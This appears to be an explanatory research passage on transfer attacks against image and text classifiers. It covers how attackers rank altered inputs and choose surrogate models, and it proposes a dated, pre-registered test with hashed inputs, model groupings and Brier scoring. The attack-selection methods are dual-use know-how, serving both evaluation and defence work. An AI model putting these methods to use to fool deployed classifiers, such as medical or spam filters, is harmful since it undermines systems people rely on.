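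In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who risks detection with every attempt. The attacker needs to pick the most promising input, without having to be certain it will work, and so ranks the candidates by their expected success on the target. An attacker who can choose among many inputs ranks the inputs, while one with a fixed input, such as a particular medical scan, ranks the possible alterations to it.

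Suppose an attacker has five altered pictures and tries them on ten test networks that were not used to prepare them. The pictures fool 10, 9, 6, 3 and 2 of the networks, an average of 60%. The attacker should use the first picture. Its true chance of fooling the target is probably below 100%, since it may have ranked first partly by luck, but it should be well above 60% if the target resembles the test networks.

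Katzir and Elovici's results suggest that choosing the image is a big advantage. On handwritten digits, success rates had a standard deviation of only 0.02 among alterations to the same image, compared with 0.18 over all images. A spammer can pick an image that is easy to attack, but someone protecting a particular photo cannot. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation among alterations to the same image was larger (0.19), so choosing among alterations would have helped more.

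Attackers can also use the test networks to check how fragile an alteration is. *SEP-Attack* (2026) picks among altered texts using only surrogates, and prefers those whose close variants also fool the surrogates. Attackers of image classifiers search for flat regions for the same reason.

Choosing the surrogate is a similar problem. In *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack*, Maho (2023) found that an attacker who picks the surrogate at random may do far worse than one who uses queries. Maho proposes FiT, which selects a good surrogate with only a few queries to the target, but an attacker can't make any queries before the target is released.

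### A dated test

To find out how well an attack works on future models, researchers would have to fix it first and then wait. They could do this in five steps:

1. Choose the surrogates, method, budget, computing time and stopping rule, and alter the inputs. Publish a dated hash of the files, which is a short fingerprint that proves later that nobody has changed them but does not reveal their contents.
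2. Write down a probability of success for each input, and name the one to use if there is only one attempt.
3. Decide which future models will count, for example every classifier that appears in a certain public collection over the next two years and reaches a certain clean accuracy. Their training, including that of any encoder, must begin after the date of the hash.
4. Try the inputs once on each model, together with the unaltered originals and copies with random noise of the same size.
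5. Report the results separately for models that are more and less closely related to the surrogates.

The last step is needed because a single average would mostly reflect which models happened to come out. If the only surrogate were a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the groups might look like this:

| Relation to the surrogate | Example of a later model |
|---|---|
| Same recipe, new seed | A retrained ResNet-50 |
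| Same family, same data | A newly trained ResNet-101 |
| New architecture, same data | A new kind of network trained on ImageNet |
| Same architecture, new data | A ResNet-50 trained on other photos |
| New architecture, new data | A new kind of network trained on other photos |

Within each group, the report should list hardened and ordinary models separately. It should also give each group's average success rate, the lowest rate on any model, and the share of inputs that fooled all the models.

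The probabilities from the second step show whether the attacker knew anything about individual inputs. If p is the probability that the attacker wrote down and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score for each attempt is

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of the attempts succeed. An attacker who gave every input a 60% chance of success would get an average score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and one who knew exactly which inputs would work would get 0. A score clearly below 0.24 would mean the attacker could tell which inputs were more likely to work before the model existed.

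The researchers would also have to keep the altered inputs secret until the end, or builders might train on them. They could publish a second, similar batch at the start. If the published batch then fooled the same models less often than the secret one, the difference would show how much publication weakens the attack.
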